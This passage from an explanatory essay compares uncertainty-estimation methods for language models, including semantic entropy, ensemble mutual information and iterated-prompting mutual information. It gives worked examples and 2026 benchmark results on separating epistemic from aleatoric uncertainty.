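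That name is misleading if we want to know why the model is uncertain. A model that never learned the capital of Australia may spread its probability over several cities, and more training data would fix this. A model asked to name a moon of Mars might say Phobos 70% of the time and Deimos 30%, and it would always be right. Both cases can score 0.611 nats. Farquhar and colleagues say that they don't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues conclude in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) that the methods they review only partly separate them in practice, especially on open-ended questions with several valid answers.

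An ensemble of k models could measure disagreement about the answer itself if we sampled answers from each model, grouped them all by meaning and calculated the mutual information between group and model. This can't exceed the mutual information between full text and model, since the text determines the meaning. It would also ignore differences of style, which can push the full-text mutual information to its ceiling of ln k for long texts even when the models agree on the facts. Kuhn and colleagues mention mutual information over meanings as a possible extension, but didn't use it because they wanted a method for existing models, which are rarely available as ensembles.

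Semantic entropy fails worst when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect confabulations, which are errors that change with the random seed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token-level confidence could in principle catch some consistent errors, if the model gives its own answer a low probability. I don't expect it to catch many.

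If ten ordinary samples repeat the same wording, the model almost certainly gives that wording a high probability. When the wording varies, each version may have a low probability only because there are many ways to say the same thing.

### Asking again after showing an answer

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to look for epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. They ask the model a question, add its answer to the prompt and ask again. The score is the mutual information between the answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe this score as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the answers and the product of their marginal distributions.

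The main assumption is that context doesn't change aleatoric uncertainty. If a question has several valid answers, including one of them in the prompt should not change the model's probabilities for the next answer, but it may change them if the model is guessing.

This assumption leads to a bound. Let q be the model's joint distribution over two successive answers, with q₁ and q₂ for each answer separately, and let r be the true distribution of answers. If repeated answers are independent under the truth, then

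KL(q ‖ r × r) = I(y₁; y₂) + KL(q₁ ‖ r) + KL(q₂ ‖ r) ≥ I(y₁; y₂).

The mutual information is therefore a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth, so a high score shows that the model's distribution of answers is wrong. The error may be in the other two terms, so a model can have a low score and still be far from the truth. For example, a model that always outputs "Sydney" scores zero whether or not that answer is correct.

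Suppose instead that the model is split evenly between Canberra and Sydney, and that it repeats the city in the earlier answer 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, calculated the same way as point A's BALD score. A model that names Phobos or Deimos at random, regardless of the earlier answer, correctly scores zero. But if it treats the second prompt as a request for a different moon and always switches, it scores 0.693, which is higher than the score of the model guessing between Canberra and Sydney.

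Ten pairs of answers take 20 generations, and the second round has to wait for the first. Ten pairs are also too few for open-ended questions if mutual information is estimated by counting. When the ten first answers are all different and the ten second answers are too, the estimated mutual information is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, even if the first and second answers are independent.

### Recent comparisons

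Two studies from 2026 compare these scores by their prediction rejection ratio, the measure Malinin and Gales used for finding bad outputs. The scale here runs from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures on 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one leaves out information needed to answer it. The table gives averages over four open-weight models and GPT-4.1.

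| Measure | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy, no grouping | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Probability of the answer given | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

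Semantic density measures how much of the model's probability falls on answers close in meaning to its main answer. It was the best measure on single-answer questions, but not on the others.

Grouping samples by meaning made almost no difference here, and the probability of one answer, which needs no extra samples, did nearly as well. The prompt asked for short answers, which leave little room for paraphrase. By contrast, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that methods comparing the meanings of samples beat token-level scores by the widest margin on a benchmark of long answers about images.

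When a question has N equally likely valid answers, each has a probability of 1/N, so a model that knows all of them looks uncertain. This hurt the larger models most. Semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that small models may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. Missing information caused the opposite error. When a question was ambiguous, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, and none asked for clarification more than 3.5% of the time.

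The most impressive result was GPT-4.1's stated confidence, which scored 0.855 on single-answer questions. But that score depends on few errors, because GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those 539 questions wrong. The score fell to 0.320 when all three question types were combined. A smaller test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed a similar decline, but it covered only measures that don't need token probabilities.

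Staliūnaitė and colleagues included the iterated-prompting score. They trained a separate small network to predict errors from each measure. These are their results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where more than half of the questions are ambiguous, and on TriviaQA, where about 16% are.

| Measure | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.753 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.738 |
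| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Iterated-prompting mutual information | 0.014 | 0.204 |
| All six measures tested | 0.555 | 0.787 |

CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by how much that answer differs from the other samples. The iterated-prompting score was barely better than random on AmbigQA, whose questions it should handle best. The comparison doesn't show why, but models may respond to an earlier answer for reasons unrelated to ignorance, and estimating the score from few samples may add errors.

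Staliūnaitė and colleagues had more success with a separate model that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. Using its predictions alongside semantic entropy raised the result from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The separate model needs training questions labelled for ambiguity, and the gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report these results.
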